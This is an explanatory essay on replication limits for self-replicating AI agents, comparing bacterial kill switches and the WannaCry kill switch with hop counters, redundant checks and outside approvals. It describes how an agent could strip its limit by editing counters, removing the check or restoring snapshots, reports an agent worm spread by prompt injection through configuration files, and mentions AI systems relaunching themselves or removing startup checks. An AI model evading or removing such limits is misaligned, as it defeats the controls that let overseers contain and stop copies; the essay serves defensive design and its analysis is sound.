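Chan, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *'Deadman' and 'Passcode' microbial kill switches for bacterial containment*, built circuits that kill the cell instead of withholding something it needs. A cell with the Deadman switch makes a toxin unless a particular synthetic chemical is present. The switch contains two repressors that block each other, and the researchers designed it so that the repressor that leads to the cell's death always dominates when the chemical is absent.

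The Passcode switch lets the cell live only under one combination of three chemical signals. Each of its repressors joins the part of one protein that senses a chemical to the part of another that binds DNA, so researchers can change the combination without redesigning the whole circuit.

According to Torres and colleagues, at least one cell in a million escaped most circuits with a single toxin, often because a mutation had disabled the toxin. Fewer than one in 100 million escaped circuits with two killing mechanisms, even after four days. In the Deadman switch, the second mechanism is an enzyme that destroys a protein the cell needs, and it still works if the toxin gene is broken.

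Chan and colleagues also grew cells for four days with the survival signals present and tested samples along the way. Both switches killed less efficiently over time, so they had started to fail before they were needed. Most of the escapers that were sequenced had mutations in their toxin genes.

### Why lineages without a limit take over

A toxin gene usually produces a little toxin even when switched off, which slows the cell's growth. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* (2024) explains that mutants without a working switch therefore outcompete the other cells and become the majority as the culture keeps growing. For the same reason, *Safety by design* (2023) recommends that engineered cells grow about as well as natural ones in their intended environment.

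Even a small fitness disadvantage can matter over many generations. In one of Gallagher's competition experiments, a strain with one controlled gene was 8% less fit than its unmodified ancestor. Suppose one cell in a million has lost the safeguard and recovered the full 8%. The ratio of these mutants to other cells would then grow by a factor of 2^0.08 per generation, and the mutants would make up half the population after about 250 generations.

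In Gallagher's strains, the frequency of escape mutants stayed roughly stable over 110 generations with the chemicals present. An 8% advantage would have made the mutants about 450 times as common, so losing the safeguard probably gave them little benefit while the chemicals were available.

Cells that have lost the limit have a far greater advantage once it takes effect, because the other cells stop growing or die. The same applies to self-replicating agents. In the earlier example, where each agent makes three copies and copying stops after five hops, 243 agents have a count of zero. If a random error removes the limit from one of them and its descendants inherit the error, the tenth generation after it will contain 59,049 agents. Almost all later copies will come from the faulty agent, even though no agent tried to escape.

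Competition from organisms that never had a limit can hold escapers back. When Gallagher and colleagues mixed a safeguarded strain with its unmodified ancestor in liquid without the chemicals, the share of escapers fell 100-fold over 60 hours. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* (2022) reports using duplicate switch parts and a closely related competitor strain to keep a kill switch working in mice. Agents that can rent more machines may face little such competition, at least until the machines run short.

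Another remedy removes the advantage of losing the switch. The "demon and angel" design uses the same essential gene for killing the cell and for keeping it alive, so a mutation that breaks one function also breaks the other. The encrypted weights described earlier follow the same principle, because an agent can decrypt them only through the code that checks its hop count.

### The mathematics of redundant counters

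Suppose an agent has no hops left and should stop, and it stores several copies of its counter. At each attempted replication, each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being randomly corrupted to read "continue". With only one copy, a billion attempts would produce about 100,000 escapes.

With three counters and a majority vote, the agent escapes only if at least two are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

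3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or about 3 in 100 million. With five counters, at least three have to be wrong. There are ten ways to choose three counters from five, so the probability is about 10*p*³ = 10⁻¹¹, or once in 100 billion. A billion attempts would therefore produce about 30 escapes with three counters and 0.01 with five.

An average of 0.01 escapes means a 1% chance that any agent escapes. Since one escaped agent can start an unlimited population, cutting the average from 30 escapes to 0.01 may be more valuable than cutting it from 100,000 to 30.

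A stricter rule makes the agent stop if any counter reads "stop". The agent then escapes its limit only if every counter is wrong, with probability *p*³ for three counters and *p*⁵ for five. The layers in the bacteria work this way, since any working layer should stop the cell from growing. But a single faulty counter can also stop an agent that still has hops left. The table assumes that errors towards "stop" are as likely as errors towards "continue".

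| Rule | Escapes per billion attempts that the limit should block | False stops per billion attempts that it should allow |
|---|---|---|
| One counter | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Majority of three | 30 | 30 |
| Majority of five | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any of three can stop | 0.001 | 300,000 |
| Any of five can stop | 10⁻¹¹ | 500,000 |

The stricter rule is usually better if a person can inspect a stopped agent and correct its counter, because nobody can reliably recall an agent that has escaped. A majority vote makes more sense if stopping by mistake is dangerous, for example when the agent runs something people depend on.

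These figures assume that every attempt starts with correct counters. If copies inherit errors and nothing repairs them, the errors build up. After 100 replications, each counter would have about a 1% chance of being wrong, and a majority vote of three would fail about 3 times in 10,000, which is 10,000 times as often as in the table. To prevent this, the software that makes each copy should compare the counters and correct any that disagree with the majority before lowering the count.

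That software can have a fault that changes every counter at once. Suppose this happens in one attempt per 10 million. A billion attempts would then produce 100 escapes from this cause alone, so the total would be about 130 with three counters and 100 with five. Going from three counters to five would prevent only about 30 of the 130 escapes.

### When an agent removes every copy

An agent that can locate all five of its counters can deliberately edit them to get more hops. Under a majority rule, it needs to change only three. As counters are added, the chance that random errors corrupt them all shrinks exponentially, but the number of deliberate edits needed grows only in proportion, and a short script could change a thousand counters.

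A self-replicating agent may not need to edit any counters to escape its replication limit. The software has to compare the counters somewhere, and removing that comparison strips the limit however many counters there are. The Toronto worm removed a start-up check in a similar way. Restoring an old snapshot also resets every counter inside it at once.

Suppose 1% of agents try to strip their limit, each edit succeeds 95% of the time, and any remaining counter can stop the agent. With one counter, 0.95% of agents would escape. With five, all five edits would have to succeed, which happens 77% of the time, so 0.77% would escape. The four extra counters prevent less than a fifth of the deliberate escapes, but they make a random escape 10¹⁶ times less likely. The small benefit against deliberate escapes disappears if agents can retry failed edits.

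Redundancy is powerful when copies fail independently, but the agent's decision to escape affects every counter. Storing more copies in the same files does not make their failures independent.

Human cells carry many copies of a division counter, and a single enzyme can reset them all. These counters are telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. In most body cells, telomeres get shorter with each division, and the cell normally stops dividing when some of them become too short. A human cell has 92 telomeres, two on each of its 46 chromosomes, but it doesn't need 92 separate mutations to escape this limit. Through random changes and selection, most cancers reactivate telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres and whose gene the cells already carry. Cancer cells also have to overcome other limits on growth, which is why, as Gallagher and colleagues note, a tumour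 needs at least two mutations.

### Limits written in prompts

A limit written as a sentence in a prompt can decay as language models restate it. *AgentWorm* (titled *ClawWorm* in an earlier version) tested three routes between OpenClaw agents, with 30 chains of up to five hops for each route, and some of its malicious instructions decayed in this way.

| How the instructions travelled | Average chain length in hops | Success rate per hop |
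|---|---|---|
| Fixed web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on package | 4.8 | 96% |
| Message written by the model | 3.0 | 74% |

The messages became vaguer even though the worm checked for this. The sending agent asked the recipient to paste back what it had saved, compared this word by word with the intended text, and sent corrections. The success rates also reflect other problems, such as agents refusing to cooperate, so the 74% figure does not measure how often the wording survived.

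This kind of drift ends a chain if it makes the instructions to spread too vague, but the chain can continue if the sentence limiting the number of hops becomes too vague. After many hops, the remaining chains would tend to be those that had kept the instructions to spread but lost the limit, much as bacteria without a working kill switch take over a culture.

Repeating the limit in the prompt might not help much. A sentence with a 90% chance of surviving each restatement would have a 59% chance of surviving five. If a prompt contained three such sentences and their chances were independent, at least one would survive 93% of the time. But the same model restates all three at once, so it might merge them because they repeat each other, or drop them all as irrelevant. The limit's chance of surviving would then stay close to 59%.

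The limit is safer in a file that software copies exactly. In a separate test, the worm's instructions were still in the main configuration file of all 90 infected agents after five restarts. A hop limit in that file could be just as stable. But the worm had got its instructions there by persuading agents to rewrite the file, and similar persuasion could remove a limit.

The worm also used redundancy to survive, writing instructions in two parts of the configuration file, one set to run at startup and one to respond to messages. An agent that refused to carry out the harmful task could therefore still spread the worm. *AgentWorm* recommends checking the entire file against a cryptographic tag based on the owner's credentials and restoring a known good version if the check fails, which would remove both sets of instructions. Redundant copies in one file therefore give little protection against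 anyone who controls the file, whether that is a defender removing a worm or an agent removing its own replication counters.

### Where extra copies still help

Extra copies of a replication limit can slow an agent down if it doesn't know where they all are. Suppose a designer hides ten counters, any of which can stop the agent, and the agent has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. It would find all ten only about 35% of the time. But if it missed one, its next attempt to copy itself would fail, and it could search again. It could also tell other agents what it had found.

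A hidden counter may therefore be more useful for detecting changes than for preventing them. If it silently reported a mismatch to someone outside instead of blocking the copy, the agent would get no signal that it had missed a counter. The report would have to leave the machine by a route the agent couldn't cut off, and someone would have to act on it.

Copies of a replication limit can protect better when different parties hold them, provided the agent needs their approval to replicate. Suppose three organisations each keep their own record of an agent's replicas, and the agent has a 5% chance of breaking into or deceiving each one. If all three must approve a new replica, the agent has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting a false approval, as long as the three outcomes are independent. If all three use the same software and the agent can exploit a flaw in it, the chance could be as high as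 5%. The organisations should therefore use different software, staff and cloud companies, much as Gallagher's later strains used different repressors.

Requiring all three approvals also lets any one organisation block legitimate copies, even by accident. If each organisation is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of legitimate requests will fail. Accepting any two approvals would reduce this to about 0.03% but would raise the agent's chance of getting a false approval from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 140.

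## The WannaCry kill switch: when an easily removed limit still helps

Even a limit that is easy to remove can prevent a lot of damage if nobody removes it in time. A clear example is WannaCry, a worm that spread between Windows computers in May 2017, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them.

### How registering a web address stopped the worm

WannaCry broke into computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On each new computer, the worm first tried to connect to a website with a long, random-looking address. It quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the files and attacked other computers. Nobody owned the address when the attack began, so the connection normally failed and the worm went ahead.

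Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, saw the worm contacting the address and registered it, not knowing that this would stop the worm. UNIAN's *Killswitch found to stop spread of ransomware cyberattack* reports that the registration cost him $10.69. Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2017), explained in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* that he had registered several thousand malware addresses in the previous year, partly to track infections.

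Sources disagree about when the kill switch was discovered. Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, puts it at about 10 a.m. US Eastern time, or 3 p.m. in Britain. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) and Smart's official *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) both put it in the evening. This may be because, by Hutchins's account, he registered the address in the afternoon but researchers didn't work out what it did until the evening. A colleague at first told him that the registration had triggered the encryption. The attack had started at around 9 a.m. British time, so the worm had probably spread freely for about six hours before he registered the address.

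The check may not have been meant as a limit. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) gives two theories. The attackers may have wanted an emergency stop, or a way for the worm to recognise a sandbox, an isolated system in which researchers study malware. Some sandboxes answer every web request, so a reply from an address that nobody owns would reveal one. Hutchins favoured the second theory.

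WannaCry carried the check in its own code, but the value it checked was stored outside the worm, in the internet's address records. Restoring an old copy of the worm therefore did not reset that value, and registering a single domain stopped every unmodified copy that could reach the address. A hop count stored in an agent's own files lacks both advantages. In both cases, anyone who can edit the program can remove the check.

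Storing the value outside the worm also meant somebody had to keep the address working. Neino testified that unidentified attackers repeatedly tried to knock the company's servers offline, which would have let the worm run again. Defenders could cause the same problem by blocking the address as suspicious, so DShield, a site for network defenders, told them to keep it reachable.

### What the delay achieved

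The National Audit Office reports that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Kryptos Logic, which ran the address, published much higher estimates. It released two reports with the main title *WannaCry* in 2017, the first two weeks after the outbreak and a follow-up in December.

| What the company estimated or counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computers disrupted before the registration | a few hundred thousand | Kryptos Logic, May |
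| Computers affected before the registration | 1–2 million | Neino, June |
| Computers infected but not disrupted, first two weeks | 2–3 million | Kryptos Logic, May |
| Infection attempts stopped, first month | over 60 million | Neino, June |
| Infection attempts stopped, to December | about 900 million | Kryptos Logic, December |

The first two rows differ several-fold although they come from the same company. Its servers recorded internet addresses, and a whole office of computers can share one address. The last two rows count attempts, including repeated infections and restarts of the same computer, so they are a poor guide to how many computers the check saved.

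The effect is easier to see in England's National Health Service. The worm locked devices at 34 hospital trusts. Of these, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached before the registration. Over the next four months, officials identified another 21 trusts whose systems had contacted the address without being locked. Some of these trusts may have contacted it only as part of security work, but the others had probably been infected and escaped the damage.

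Staff used the weekend to repair and protect computers. By Sunday evening, two days after the outbreak, 3,486 general practices (44%) had installed the patches. The worm had infected 595 practices, and technicians had rebuilt and patched 95% of them by the following Wednesday. The security specialist Ryan Kalember, quoted by UNIAN, thought the registration came too late for Europe and Asia but gave organisations in the United States time to patch.

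The delay was this useful partly because a patch already existed, and Microsoft quickly released one for older versions of Windows that it no longer supported. If the worm had used a flaw that nobody knew how to fix, defenders could have disconnected computers over the weekend but not patched them.

### Versions that ignored the check

Hutchins warned the next day that nothing prevented the attackers from removing the check and trying again. A modified version that kept the check but used a new address reached a computer in Russia early on 14 May, about a day and a half after the registration. In *WannaCry* (2017), the researcher Matt Suiche, writing as msuiche, describes finding the new address in less than a minute and registering it. This stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading that version. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports another new address, which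 the company registered on 15 May.

Suiche also examined a version with no working check. Someone had edited the finished program rather than rebuilding it from source code, which suggests that the editor was not one of the worm's creators. This version could spread, but the part that encrypted files was damaged and didn't work. Suiche expected the attackers to fix this soon.

They seem never to have done so on a large scale. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* analysed 5.1 million attempted infections that the security company Sophos blocked in the last three months of 2018. These involved 12,481 versions of the worm, and the original accounted for only 40 attempts. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the versions, which made up 97.8% of the attempts. All of them bypassed the kill-switch check and had a damaged encryption component. The most common was the file Suiche had examined in May 2017.

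These figures cover only copies that were trying to spread. An original copy that could reach the address would quit and never appear in the data, so many computers could still have been infected with the original. Jamie Hankins, who also worked on the registration, said the check had prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. That number may be too high, because some edited versions still contacted the address but ignored the result, and a server would have recorded those visits as successes.

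Edited versions could still do damage. SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt* reports that a variant stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker for two days in August 2018, although the word "variant" doesn't establish whether it ignored the kill-switch check.

WannaCry's check therefore worked very well for about two days, but after that its success depended on luck. A small edit would have been enough to produce a version with no check and working encryption, and releasing it that weekend could have undone much of the benefit.

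### The case for friction

A limit that makes copying harder or slower without preventing it is most useful against accidents, because a program stuck in a loop does not try to get around the limit. Sakana AI's research system once wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. A counter passed correctly to each new process would probably have stopped it, even if the counter was easy to edit.

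An easily removed limit also keeps working on every copy that nobody has edited. Removing WannaCry's check affected only the edited version, and the original still stopped wherever it could reach the kill-switch address. Similarly, an agent that strips its own hop count removes the limit for itself and its descendants, but the limit still applies to the rest of the population unless the agent shares the edit.

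A limit can hold back agents that lack the skill to remove it, although this protection is weakening. WannaCry couldn't edit itself, so its check lasted until a person changed it. The Toronto worm used a model small enough to run on one GPU to remove a start-up check. An agent might remove such a check in the time it takes to trace a failed launch and write a fix.

Removing a limit may also leave evidence. Sophos could tell the edited versions of WannaCry apart because any change to a file changes its fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents. An agent would rarely need to open the file that holds its hop count during ordinary work, so a monitoring program could raise an alarm when it does. The agent would have to be unable to edit that program.

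### The case against friction

A weak limit can make people think a problem is solved. In May 2017, Kryptos Logic suggested that the managers of many infected computers assumed they were safe because the worm did no visible damage while the address was online. Those computers still had the flaw, and other attackers could use it. In late June another destructive worm, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw. FedEx put its losses from NotPetya at about $300 million.

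Neino described a hospital on the US east coast that accounted for about 275,000 blocked infection attempts in two days in June, and thought the hospital very likely still did not know about them. An agent's operator could make a similar mistake by treating a hop count as proof that the number of copies is under control, instead of counting the copies.

Selection also works against limits, because copies that ignore them eventually take over, as happened with the bacteria that lost their kill switches. The Sophos data closely fit this pattern. The surviving versions of WannaCry also had broken encryption, which probably helped them because a worm that locks no files attracts less attention. Selection may likewise favour copies of a self-replicating agent that ignore their hop count but otherwise behave normally.

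A faulty check can make matters worse by giving the agent a good reason to edit it, as happened in Toronto. If a hop count sometimes blocks copies it should allow, an agent or its operator will learn to treat a refusal as a fault. Adding more counters could increase this risk, since each false stop is another reason to remove the limit.

### What happens with 364 copies

A simple model helps to weigh these arguments. In the earlier example, an agent with a hop count of five produced a population of 364, including itself. Suppose each of them strips its limit with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

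1 − (1 − *p*)^364

At a *p* of 1%, the chance that the limit fails somewhere is about 97%. At 0.01%, it is about 3.6%. If only the 243 agents with no hops left have a reason to strip the limit, the chance at a *p* of 1% is still 91%.

But copies of one model tend to act alike. In the extreme case where they all make the same choice, the chance that at least one strips the limit is the same as for a single copy.

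| Chance for one copy | At least one strips, if independent | Average number that strip when any do | At least one strips, if all act alike | Number that strip when any do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 3.7 | 1% | 364 |
| 0.1% | 31% | 1.2 | 0.1% | 364 |
| 0.01% | 3.6% | 1.0 | 0.01% | 364 |

Both extremes give the same long-run average of 3.64 stripped limits per population at a rate of 1%. Similar behaviour makes failures much rarer but far larger. Defenders might be able to find and stop four unrestricted agents, but they would have much more trouble with 364.

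Real agents probably fall in between. Suppose that in 99% of populations, each copy has a 0.01% chance of stripping its limit. In the other 1%, some shared circumstance, such as a task that can't be finished within the allowance, raises that chance to 90%. The average chance for one copy is then about 0.9%. If each copy independently had that average chance, at least one would strip its limit in 96% of populations. With the shared circumstance, at least one does so in only about 4.5% of populations, but in more than a fifth of those, around 328 copies do.

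To show with 95% confidence that independent copies strip their limits less than 0.01% of the time, a researcher would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the copies act alike, repeating one situation thousands of times reveals little, so the researcher should test many different situations instead. Even then, the tests could miss a situation in which the copies strip their limits.

### When friction is worth having

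If *N* copies reach the limit and each independently has a chance *p* of stripping it, the chance that none does is roughly *e*^(−*Np*). Keeping that chance at 90% or higher requires *Np* to be at most about 0.1, which allows about ten copies if *p* is 1%, or about a thousand if it is 0.01%. A limit that takes effect after one hop and three copies is therefore much more likely to hold than one that takes effect after five hops and 243 copies. But a tight limit may also raise *p*, because agents will more often run out of hops before they finish their work. The limit should allow the copies that the task needs and few others.

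A removable limit also helps if removing it takes time. In Palisade's demonstration, each hop took about 54 minutes. If defenders need 5.4 hours to stop an agent that has no limit and makes three copies per hop, it has time for six hops, and the newest generation will contain 729 agents. If removing a limit takes up 3.6 of those hours, the agent has time for only two hops, and the newest generation will contain nine. If removing it takes a minute, the defenders gain almost nothing.

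The defenders gain this time only if they know the limit has taken effect. An agent with a hop count should therefore report every refused copy to a person or to an outside monitoring system. In WannaCry's case, the servers at the registered address provided this information, and Kryptos Logic passed it to the authorities so that they could warn victims.

The gain also disappears if the weak limit replaces a stronger control, such as a cap on the number of machines an agent can rent. Suppose the stronger control fails with probability *s*, the weak limit fails with probability *w*, and the two fail independently. With both in place, the agent escapes with probability *sw*, which is lower than *s*. But suppose there is also a probability *c* that having the weak limit leads the designer to omit the stronger control. The overall chance of escape is then

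*w*[(1 − *c*)*s* + *c*]

Adding the weak limit helps only if this is less than *s*, which means that

*c* < *s*(1 − *w*) / [*w*(1 − *s*)]

Suppose the stronger control fails 2% of the time. With 364 independent copies and a failure rate of 0.01% per copy, the weak limit fails 3.6% of the time, and it is worth adding unless the chance that it will displace the stronger control exceeds 55%. At a rate of 1% per copy, the weak limit fails 97% of the time, and even a 1 in 1,000 chance of displacement is too high. This calculation somewhat undervalues friction because it ignores accidents and any time gained. Even so, it shows that a little false assurance can cancel the benefit of a very weak limit.

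### Planning for agents that misbehave

Official advice on AI agents also favours planning for failure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and maintain continuous visibility. According to *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, a TinyFish company newsletter that quotes the guidance, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

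These principles aren't specific to hop counts, but an editable counter can't satisfy them alone. It can't restrain an agent that changes it, and it can't stop copies that are already running. An organisation that followed the principles could still use a counter to catch accidents. It would also use accounts the agent can't control to cap the agent's machines and spending, keep its own list of running copies, and be able to cancel their credentials if the list grew unexpectedly.
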